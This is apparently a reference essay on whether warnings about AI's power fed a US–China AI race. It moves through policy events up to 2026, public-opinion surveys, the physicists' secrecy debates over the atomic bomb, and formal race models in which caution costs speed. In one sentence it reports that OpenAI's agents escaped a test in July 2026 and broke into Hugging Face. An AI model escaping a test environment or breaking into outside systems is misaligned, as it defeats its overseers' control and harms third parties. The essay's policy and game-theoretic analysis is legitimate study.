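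The recommendation came after the essay and shares much with it, but that doesn't show that the commissioners took their idea from the essay. Neither idea was new. Altman had used the Manhattan Project comparison with officials seven years earlier. In 2021 a national commission on AI under Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment. Jacob Helberg, a member of the 2024 commission whom Transformer describes as an adviser to Palantir's chief executive, was already interested in competition with China. The essay probably did make it easier to talk about AGI in particular.

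The Biden administration offers stronger evidence for Karnofsky's fear. Transformer reports that after ChatGPT's release, some key members of the administration came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would dominate permanently. A group of technology leaders, investors and foundations appears to have shaped this thinking. Two of the institutions involved, the think tanks CSET and RAND, had received money from Karnofsky's Open Philanthropy, which now funds most of Transformer's work. Jason Matheny, one of the people behind the October 2022 chip controls, had studied existential risk at Oxford.

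So people who worried about catastrophe helped bring the idea of AI as a competition into government, or at least worked alongside those who did. Axios reporters who spoke privately to Biden's senior officials wrote that every conversation "came back to China". The officials' other concerns were ethics, misinformation and job losses. That list doesn't include the risk that AI might escape its builders' control, which is the part Karnofsky expected listeners not to take in.

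The Biden administration's chip controls are weak evidence that talk of AI's power pushed governments to compete. The administration imposed them the month before ChatGPT came out, so the excitement that followed cannot have caused them. Limiting a rival's chips is also different from rushing to build AI. It can start a contest over supply, but it can also give the leader time to be careful, which is partly why it appealed to some people worried about safety. Biden also signed an executive order on AI that the industry's allies considered far too restrictive. His officials seem to have wanted both to beat China and to regulate American companies.

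Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long doubted that AGI is near, blames the people who said it was. He argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that their warnings backfired and that everyone may now suffer as a result. He wants society to prepare for dangerous AI, but starting from "a realistic assessment of the present". His evidence that short timelines were wrong includes failures by 2025 models at telling the time and counting letters, and models have improved greatly since then. He sincerely thinks the alarmists were mistaken, so he is not asking anyone to understate AI.

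One can also accept nearly everything Aschenbrenner says about AI's power and reach the opposite conclusion. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the assumptions that usually motivate a race: superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states act rationally to survive. A state that expects to be at the winner's mercy then has reason to attack before the race ends. The paper adds that a race would also increase the risks of losing control of the AI and undermining democracy at home. The argument about war depends on AI being that powerful, because a modest AI would give no state a reason to attack. An expert who played down AI's power to avoid encouraging a race could not make this argument against racing.

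### The Action Plan of July 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. On the same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones. David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy at the White House, said R1 showed that Trump "was right to rescind the Biden EO". Given the timing, R1 can hardly have caused the decision, but Sacks used it to justify the decision afterwards.

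Six months later the administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. It announces a race for "global dominance" in its first line and calls for fewer regulations, faster construction of data centres and more military purchases of AI. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* criticises it for treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one winner. Yet the plan makes only three substantive references to China, the supposed opponent, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox*.

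Several of Trump's advisers did not believe AGI was near, which suggests that experts' talk of AGI did not produce this plan. Sriram Krishnan called the idea that AGI is imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". For Sacks, winning meant that the world would run on American chips and software, so he was content to sell China chips that Biden's officials had wanted to keep from it. The administration still said it was in a race after changing its mind about how powerful AI would soon be.

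Other people were giving governments reasons to race. OpenAI's comments on the plan mentioned China more than 30 times and tied every request to it, including one about copyright. The day after the inauguration, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". In 2024, opponents of a California bill on AI safety tests had warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI", and Lawfare quotes nearly identical arguments for stopping states from making their own AI laws. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) called the race "a convenient fiction that marshals money and minds".

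Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who campaigns against building AGI, thinks the race to build it has deeper causes than rhetoric. In Keep the Future Human, he argues that companies want AGI because it could replace workers one for one, in a world economy of about $100 trillion where wages are a large share of costs. He says military leaders privately ask "how do we get this first?" He doesn't say how he knows this, but the profit motive is clear without inside information. A government that wants economic growth and a strong army has reason to support AI even if no one has frightened it.

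People abroad do seem to have taken a message from the plan. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America (and a different person from David Sacks), was in Shanghai for a conference when it came out. A Chinese participant told one meeting there that the plan's opening line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is just one remark, but it suggests how race rhetoric in one country could do harm in a rival country, by weakening the people there who argue for caution. An official who writes "dominance" at the top of a national strategy is much better placed to cause this than an expert who publishes a forecast.

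### The calls to slow down in 2026

By September 2026, people inside the leading companies were asking governments and rivals to slow everyone down. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called racing ahead at all costs "absurd" for anyone who understands the stakes. He did not think any lab could responsibly keep expanding its models at full speed for much longer. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on getting AI to do what its makers intend, agreed that AI could kill everyone, and he put the chance of that happening within ten years above 10%.

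A few days later, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating with other countries. Altman said he agreed.

These were the warnings Karnofsky had hoped for, since they were about harm to the builders and came from people who would know. The administration still responded in terms of competition. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," and added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes how such reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

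Like Altman in 2015, Bessent could accept every warning about the danger and still not want to slow down, because his answer depends on a claim about a rival. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke dispute that claim, and it would matter less under an agreement that China could not secretly break. Bessent also had reason to question how sincere the companies were. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory audits in states including Massachusetts.

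Even so, the government also took steps to manage AI's risks. On 25 September, after Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on superintelligence, Axios reported. Four days later, the Associated Press reported that Trump and the heads of six technology companies had signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. On the same day, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. Shortly before, he had said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes".

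It is uncertain how much of this came from the warnings. According to Transformer, the two governments were already considering official talks on AI in the spring, with Bessent to lead them. In May The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted reports that Trump, who had at first taken a light-touch approach, was considering government oversight of new models. In July OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which gave officials an actual incident to react to even if they distrusted every forecast. The September warnings may have sped up steps that were already being discussed, but they did not get the companies the slower race they were asking for.

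*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives a more hopeful view of what warnings can do. It argues that countries could choose a moratorium out of self-interest once they think that losing control of AI would harm them enough, and that their estimate of that harm has been rising. In 2023 hundreds of experts signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Later that year 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which raised concerns about catastrophic risks. By May 2024, eleven countries and the European Union had agreed to set up a network of AI safety institutes.

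This sequence is at least as suggestive as the one from Aschenbrenner to the call for a Manhattan Project, but it suggests that the talk led governments to cooperate. In both cases, one event following another does not prove that the first caused the second. The cooperation also produced declarations and research bodies but no limits on what anyone could build. The network left out Chinese institutions, as Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke point out, so this cooperation suited a government still intent on beating China.

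### What do worried people want?

Survey experiments can isolate the effect of a message in a way that historical evidence cannot, because researchers randomly assign who reads what. The best-known one on this subject, now quite old, was part of a nationally representative survey of 2,000 American adults reported in Zhang and Dafoe's *Artificial intelligence* (2019). The experiment appears in the chapter on China, the Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*.

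Everyone in it first read that "leading analysts believe that an AI arms race is beginning", with America and China investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, weapons and propaganda. Some people then read one of three short news articles:

- The first said that America should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior security official.
- The second said that the arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
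- The third gave the same warning about war, but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

The articles did little to change what people wanted, except that the one quoting Musk made readers less willing to see America invest more in military AI. In that case, a warning about danger reduced support for racing. But the Hawking article contained the same warning and had no clear effect, which suggests that the result is fragile.

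The experiment also can't show what race rhetoric does, because the people who read no article had already been told that a race was beginning. And it doesn't test the warning that matters most to Karnofsky, that AI could turn on the country that built it. Its readers learned instead that AI could lead to a war between two countries.

More recent surveys mostly ask people what they already think. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries how strongly they agreed that AI requires regulation, and those who saw AI as a high risk agreed more. Support was highest in China, Britain and the United States, so the public in both supposed racing countries wants rules. The study's experiment varied the features of proposed regulations, not the warnings people read. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that Americans who saw more risk in AI were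 also more likely to support slowing it down or banning some uses. Neither finding shows that a warning would change anyone's mind, because people who like regulation may be quicker to see risks, or a general distrust of companies may produce both attitudes.

Americans also care about leading in AI. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats consider it important for their country to be the leader. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that the public broadly shares the White House's view of a competitive race. A person can want both American leadership and strict rules, and a poll that asks about each separately won't show which they would choose if the two conflicted.

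Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 most voters preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead as a result. The firm had found much the same among 2,299 registered voters a year earlier. Republicans supported regulation less than Democrats did, but more Republicans favoured it than opposed it, even when the question mentioned China. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports a similar result, though a coalition of artists campaigning for restrictions on AI paid for that poll.

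Among the general public, then, people who fear AI more are more likely to support regulation, and the one experiment that tested how a danger message affects support for racing found that it fell slightly. But these surveys questioned only ordinary adults, and Karnofsky's worry was not mainly about them. A national-security official may react differently to the same warning, because the official has a budget, a rival to watch and a career that may depend on not falling behind.

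## What did silence and warning do in the race for the atomic bomb?

Nuclear physicists faced a similar choice in the 1930s, over a weapon that nobody yet knew how to build. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the most eminent of them, publicly dismissed atomic power. In 1939 others tried to keep their discoveries out of the journals, and when that failed, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning the American president that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Historians have since read the physicists' letters and government files from several countries, so they can say a good deal about what each choice led to.

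### Rutherford's "moonshine"

Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, said in September 1933 that anyone looking for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". A few weeks later, a Canadian newspaper printed a fuller and more careful version, reproduced on the quotations page *Ernest Rutherford*. In it, he called bombarding atoms "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy" and said the knowledge might some day be of practical value, though there was "no indication of it yet".

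Rutherford's remark was correct for the methods of 1933. Europhysics News (2011) points out that it holds for a single reaction but not for a chain reaction. Nobody discovered fission, the splitting of uranium that makes such a chain possible, until December 1938, after Rutherford had died.

The historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford took the prospect more seriously in private, citing his advice to Maurice Hankey, a senior British defence official, to keep an eye on the subject. Rutherford also had a motive for discouraging talk of atomic power. According to Science News' *Atomic Anatomy*, he feared that people might release the atom's energy before they had learned to live in peace. But the University of Auckland's *Happy Birthday, Ernest Rutherford* says he saw little practical use in his work until new discoveries changed his mind just before his death.

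These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Even someone with no idea how to build an enormous weapon would have reason to mention a small chance of one to a defence official. Rutherford could have feared atomic energy as a distant possibility and still have meant what he said about the experiments of the day. He understated the danger only if he put the chances higher in private than in public, and his fear of war does not show that he did.

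Whatever Rutherford meant, his speech did not discourage Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled to England from the Nazis. Szilard later recalled that a report of the speech made him think about how to prove Rutherford wrong.

### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

Szilard's answer was the chain reaction. If one neutron, a particle in the nucleus, could make an atom release two more, each of those could strike another atom, and the reaction would double at every step. *Scientists with a secret* (1976), by the historian Spencer Weart, describes how Szilard tried to control the idea. He patented it and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves.

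Leading British physicists thought Szilard's chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the versions he then had in mind. They also suspected that he wanted the patent for money, and they found the idea of secrecy in science alien. Szilard had expected resistance. He wrote that to many people, action would seem "premature" until it was too late to act.

News of fission reached Szilard in New York in January 1939. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, quickly saw what a chain reaction in uranium could do, but thought fission was unlikely to release enough neutrons to sustain one. When Szilard asked him to keep fission work secret, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard later said that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that one would happen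 and taking precautions. Fermi was not understating the possibility, because he sincerely doubted it.

On 2 February, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris about the danger of bombs and promised to cable if the Americans agreed on secrecy. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mentioning his own fission experiments but not secrecy. No cable came, and Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In March they published their discovery that fission releases neutrons. Fermi, under pressure from Szilard and Edward Teller, had just agreed to hold back the same result.

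Szilard carried on, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, on which a chain reaction depends. At the end of March his friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Halban with a plan. Physicists would still send papers to the journals, to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange results in manuscript. Two leading British physicists, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, promptly agreed, as did a rival group in Washington. Szilard's friends also brought in the editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly every important American physics paper. Niels Bohr went along too, though he doubted that a bomb was feasible or that the secret could be kept.

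Joliot's group refused. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, and the group feared that someone else would publish first and take the credit, along with the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. Weart suggests that a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have seemed more plausible to them. They also expected copies of the manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union. The secret seemed to be out already, because they had learned of an American press release about the Washington group's work, and a later one wrongly said that this group had discovered neutrons from fission before they did. Like Fermi and Bohr, they thought a bomb was many years away, if anyone could build one at all.

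On 22 April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, so their paper made a chain reaction look easier than it is. In Britain, the physicist George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry and two others wrote to the War Office. Weart concludes that the paper set off official nuclear research in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union, after Szilard had come "within an inch of success" in his effort to keep such results secret.

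That is fair if success means a delay. Only the groups in Paris and at Columbia were then doing the crucial experiment, so a promise between the two laboratories could have kept the result quiet for a while, but both groups thought physicists everywhere were working on it. German scientists had helped to discover fission and would probably have measured the neutrons themselves before long. Even a five-month delay would have been useful, though, because war broke out in September, and scientists in France, Germany and Britain then stopped publishing on fission anyway.

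### The results that stayed secret

American journals kept printing fission research after the war began. In February 1940 Szilard withheld his own paper on how to build a nuclear reactor, and he persuaded other physicists to hold theirs back. He saw that withholding papers hurt unknown young scientists more than famous ones and suggested a fund to compensate them.

In June, two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium, without realizing its connection to fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had already begun writing to journal editors on his own initiative, and within weeks a committee of physicists was screening American papers on fission, without government involvement. Breit expected to publish the papers eventually, with their original dates so that the authors would get credit. Britain's arrangement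 was less orderly. The Register's *Royal Society unearths top secret nuclear research* (2007) quotes the letter Blackett sent with four secret fission papers in November 1940, admitting he had forgotten about them for some months.

Secrecy worked better for some findings than for others.

| Unpublished finding | What happened elsewhere |
|---|---|
| A reactor could run, given a suitable material to slow the neutrons (Szilard, by February 1940) | French, German and Soviet groups reached the same conclusion |
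| Carbon is a suitable material (Herbert Anderson and Fermi, spring 1940) | German physicists measured carbon for themselves and got it wrong |
| A reactor could produce a new fissionable element, later called plutonium (Louis Turner, May 1940) | The Berkeley paper gave away the first step in June |
| A bomb needs only kilograms of a rare form of uranium (Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls in Britain, 1940) | Soviet physicists calculated 10 kilograms; the leading German physicist was still unsure of the amount in 1945 |

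The historian David Holloway explains in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018) that Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton based the Soviet calculation on a paper Peierls had published earlier about how to work out how much material an explosion needs. Peierls had wondered whether he should publish it.

The carbon measurement is the best case for secrecy. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold it, but agreed when George Pegram, a senior colleague at Columbia, asked too. Later in 1940, German experimenters wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen found in heavy water, and never got enough of it. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might "conceivably" have changed the course of the war.

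That possibility depends on a German mistake, because a competent measurement would have made the secret worthless. The German project also had other problems. When the armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked its leading physicist, Werner Heisenberg, what resources he needed, Heisenberg named a very small sum. Holloway mentions that the German scientists were divided and that Heisenberg may not have been eager to build a bomb. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025), a history by staff of Russia's main nuclear institute, blames the wrong priorities and poor management. A graphite reactor would have removed one obstacle, but Germany would still have had to decide to pay for a bomb. The secrecy also misled allies. French physicists who escaped to England were committed to deuterium, and the British followed them in thinking carbon an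 unlikely choice.

### What the missing papers gave away

In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as an army lieutenant, looked through recent foreign journals and found that articles on nuclear fission had disappeared. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging him to build one too. Flyorov was better placed than most readers to notice the gap because he and a colleague had discovered that uranium sometimes splits without any neutron hitting it, and their 1940 report in the *Physical Review* had drawn no comment, as the bookseller and blogger J. F. Ptak notes.

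Breit's committee had kept the physicists' results out of print, but readers could still notice that they had stopped publishing. Fission had been the most exciting subject in nuclear physics, so anyone who knew the field would expect to see something about it. Flyorov would have learned nothing if the committee had withheld only a single obscure paper.

Intelligence about the bomb reached Moscow six months before Flyorov wrote, although Scientific Russia's anniversary article, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, puts his deduction first and treats espionage as confirming it. In July 1941 a British committee known as MAUD had reported that a bomb was possible with about 25 pounds of enriched uranium. The spy John Cairncross passed the report on, and it arrived that October. Nobody acted on it. German troops were advancing on Moscow, and according to History Today's *Radioactive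 Leak*, Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, thought the British and Americans might be luring his country into an expensive dead end.

Stalin later received information about German work by another route. On 28 September 1942 he signed an order, drafted by the physicist Abram Ioffe, to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible. Holloway's account of this decision doesn't mention Flyorov's letter. Peierls, who reviewed Holloway's book on the Soviet bomb for The New York Review of Books in 1995, thought it unclear whether the letter would have made a difference on its own. Kovalchuk and colleagues give more credit to Soviet scientists, "supported by intelligence". Their account is patriotic, and it is unreliable on the American side, since it dates the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, two years too early. Most likely, Flyorov's letter helped a little and the spies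 mattered far more.

Open publication had also helped alert the Soviet authorities to the possibility of atomic weapons. In February 1941 V. A. Maslov urged the defence commissar to organise work on them, and much of his evidence came from papers published abroad. Another Soviet scientist raised the alarm because he could no longer find such papers.

Stalin and Beria knew a great deal about the Manhattan Project but "felt no urgency" on the eve of the first American test, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). Holloway estimates that about a thousand people or fewer were working on the Soviet bomb in early 1945. Two weeks after the United States destroyed Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the state's highest priority, and by 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people.

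### The letter to Roosevelt

In the summer of 1939, a few months after his secrecy plan collapsed, Szilard drafted a letter for Einstein to send to President Franklin Roosevelt, warning him about German research on nuclear weapons and urging an American response. The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard* explains that Roosevelt knew of Einstein but not of Szilard. Szilard also believed that Einstein was not afraid of making a fool of himself, which he thought was most scientists' greatest fear.

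The warning was accurate. By October, when Roosevelt received the letter, scientists at many German universities were already working on chain reactions, according to Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*. The physicists had alerted the German authorities after reading Joliot's April paper, so the failure of Szilard's first plan had helped create the danger he was warning about.

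Einstein's letter had less effect than its fame suggests. It led to an official committee that did almost nothing. When Szilard asked the committee for secrecy rules in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves. The MAUD report had more effect. The British shared it with American scientists in the summer of 1941, and after a briefing that October Roosevelt told his science adviser, Vannevar Bush, to go ahead. The historian James Hershberg told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that the Manhattan Project began only in the late summer of 1942. MAUD grew out of Frisch and Peierls's calculation, so Roosevelt would probably have had a strong reason to pursue the bomb by 1941 even if Einstein had never written. The letter may have given American physicists a useful start, but it is hard to say how much time they gained.

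In 1947 *Newsweek* quoted Einstein as saying that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb." Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) repeat the remark in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, but mistakenly say that he wrote it to Roosevelt, who had died in 1945. They argue that uncertainty about German progress helps explain why the Americans put speed ahead of safety, and note that some scholars expect a race for advanced AI to work similarly. Their example of a safety concern is Teller's fear that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. He privately urged the government to wait for more calculations and tests. His colleagues showed that this was unlikely to happen, but some worried until the first test was over.

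Einstein's regret depends on knowing how badly Germany's bomb project went, which nobody in America could have predicted in 1939. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* recounts that American intelligence eventually worked out that the Germans were far behind, but the Manhattan Project continued. Einstein's warning had been about Germany, which surrendered in May 1945. Three months later, the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan.

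## Do race models favour hiding capabilities?

In the best-known model of a race to build AI, competitors often take bigger risks when they know more about each other's abilities. The designer of a model can test this by changing what the competitors know and leaving everything else the same. Nobody can do that with a real race, for example to find out whether the Americans would have been more careful in building the atomic bomb if they had known from the start how far behind the Germans were. The model's result could be a reason for AI companies to keep their test results quiet if its assumptions fit AI, but they may not.

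### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

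Suppose one team has a capability of 0.9 and chooses a safety level of 0.6, and so scores 0.3. A less capable team, at 0.7, chooses a safety level of 0.2. It scores 0.5 and wins, and its AI has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

The maximum ability, μ, determines how much ability matters compared with carelessness. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, so if μ is 2, differences in ability can count for up to twice as much as differences in precaution. If μ is 0.5, a team with no ability and no precautions beats a team with maximum ability that takes every precaution.

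A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team could do better by changing only its own. The reasoning is simplest when nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing to an equally careful rival, so it gains εse/μ. But its AI also becomes ε more likely to cause a disaster. This matters only if the team wins, which happens one time in n, so the expected loss is ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en). Safety therefore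 falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them rises.

If each team knows only its own capability, the more capable teams can be more cautious. If everyone's capability is public, only the gap, Δ, between the best team and the runner-up matters. The leader then moves just fast enough that it isn't worthwhile for the runner-up to cut corners to overtake.

| What teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Risk of disaster for small μ | Risk of disaster for larger μ |
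|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en), if μ < en | 0 |
| Their own capability | c/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)), if μ < en − e + 1 | (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)), if μ < e | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) |

In all three cases, more enmity never makes the race safer, and a larger role for ability never makes it more dangerous. Adding teams can make the race much more dangerous. With e = 1 and μ = 2, two teams that know nobody's capability take no risk, but five run a 60% risk of disaster. This supports the worry about warnings that inspire people to found new AI companies. The one exception is that when teams know only their own capabilities and ability matters a lot, adding teams can make the race safer, because the winner is more likely to be an able team that can be cautious and still win.

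### Why publicity sometimes beats private knowledge

With two teams, the formulas give these risks for two different races:

| Race | Nobody's capability known | Each knows its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong enmity, ability matters a lot (e = 1, μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Milder enmity, ability matters less (e = 0.5, μ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Total ignorance is safest in both races, as Armstrong and colleagues find it always is. But an expert can't create it by keeping quiet, because the teams would also have to be ignorant of their own capabilities. In 2013 the three researchers thought that AI developers were close to this position, since they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. A company that has tested its own advanced model knows much more than that, whether or not it publishes the results. Hiding them moves the race from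 public knowledge towards private knowledge, so the relevant comparison is between the last two columns.

In the first race, hiding capabilities reduces the danger. Suppose the two teams have capabilities of 1.8 and 1.7. If each team knows only its own capability, the leader infers that it is probably well ahead and chooses a safety level of 0.9. If both capabilities are public, the leader sees that its rival is close behind and chooses 0.1. Close contests like this are common enough that publicity is more dangerous overall.

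In the second race, hiding capabilities makes the winner less safe on average. A team that knows only its own capability, c, chooses a safety level of c/1.5, so even the most capable team possible, with c = 0.5, chooses 0.33. It would be more careful if it knew that its rival was far behind, but it can't tell. When capabilities are public, a leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 if it is ahead by 0.25, and complete safety if it is ahead by 0.5. Some leaders still find a rival close behind and take a large risk.

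Even in the model used to argue for secrecy, secrecy is not always better. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share what they know when enmity is low and ability matters little, and to keep it private when enmity is high or ability matters a lot. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust teams would need to agree to slow down together.

### What if the better team can lose?

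In that model, the team with the highest score always wins, even if it is ahead by a millionth of a point. Emery-Xu and colleagues drop this assumption. In their model of a race between two states, each state's performance, k, is still its capability minus its safety, but performance only affects the odds. State 1 wins with this probability:

exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂))

Here m is the decisiveness of the race, or how reliably a small lead in performance wins it. At m = 0, each state has a 50% chance of winning, whatever its lead. A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52% chance of winning at m = 1, a 65% chance at m = 6, and more than a 99% chance at m = 50. As m grows without limit, the model approaches Armstrong's.

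Revealing capabilities has two opposite effects. States that learn they are far apart compete less, because the laggard is unlikely to catch up, but states that learn they are close cut corners on safety to get ahead. The second effect depends on decisiveness, meaning how likely a little extra speed is to win the race. As decisiveness falls, closely matched states that know each other's capabilities become careful more quickly than states that know only their own.

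Hiding capabilities therefore makes a race safer only if the race is highly decisive. In the paper's main example, with enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, publicity and private knowledge are equally risky at m = 6. Publicity is riskier above that value, and private knowledge is riskier below it. At m = 6, a state that gives up half of all possible precautions in an otherwise even race raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 95%.

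Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when researchers are still searching many possible approaches, and high when they are improving a technology they understand. It is hard to say which better describes AI. The belief that more computing power reliably produces better models suggests high decisiveness, but the chance that someone will find a better method suggests low decisiveness. Nobody has measured decisiveness for AI, and it may differ between building a slightly better chatbot and building the first superintelligence.

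In a plain-language summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager noted that the top AI laboratories regularly published results on capabilities and still invested heavily in safety, which Armstrong's model would not predict. This is only suggestive, since a laboratory may have other reasons to invest in safety. The researchers also cautioned against relying too much on any one model, including their own.

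One historical example from Emery-Xu and colleagues shows another danger of secrecy. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues use this to illustrate a race with private knowledge, but the Americans were mistaken as well as uninformed. In the mathematical model, states may not know a rival's capability, but they know the true range of possibilities, and nobody bluffs. Real competitors who can't see a rival's results may well guess too high, so a company could frighten its rivals more by hiding a disappointing result than by publishing it.

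### Is a close race the most dangerous kind?

In both of these models, each competitor makes a single choice. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models two states that learn about a technology over time. Each state can use the technology early or wait until it understands the technology better, and both always know who is ahead.

If the state that is behind is only moderately hostile, or too weak to have much chance of winning, it waits, and the danger grows if it catches up. But a more hostile state that is capable enough to win by gambling may use the technology before it knows how to do so safely. In that case, catching up lowers the risk, because the state can then compete without such a desperate gamble.

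Publishing a test score shows a rival where it stands, while publishing the method helps it catch up. In this model, helping a moderately hostile rival catch up can make the race more dangerous, but helping a very hostile and capable one can make it safer. Experts who withhold methods to keep a rival behind therefore do not always make the race safer. This is still not a reason to give methods to a hostile state, since the same information could also reach criminals.

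The three researchers also find that making a technology safer can sometimes increase the overall danger, because states become willing to use versions they would otherwise have avoided. Playing down the danger would encourage the same risk-taking without making the technology any safer.

### Understating the prize and understating the danger

These models are about what competitors know of each other's abilities. An expert who plays AI down may instead change how much competitors think winning is worth, or how likely they think their own AI is to cause a disaster. In both Armstrong's model and that of Emery-Xu and colleagues, those beliefs always match the truth, so citing the models as evidence that experts should understate AI goes beyond what they show.

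Such beliefs aren't hard to add, though. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that enmity (e) can be high either because the competitors are bitter rivals or because the technology may give the winner a big advantage. If competitors come to think that AI is less powerful, e falls, even if they dislike each other as much as ever.

The following illustrative calculation is original to this reference. It uses Armstrong's model with two teams that know neither their own capability nor each other's, and it sets both μ and the true value of e to 1. The last column gives the real risk of disaster, whatever the teams believe.

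| What both teams believe | Safety they choose | Real risk |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0.5 | 50% |
| Winning matters half as much (e = 0.5) | 1 | 0% |
| Disaster has a probability of 0.8(1 − s), when it is really 1 − s | 0.25 | 75% |
| Both of these falsehoods | 0.75 | 25% |

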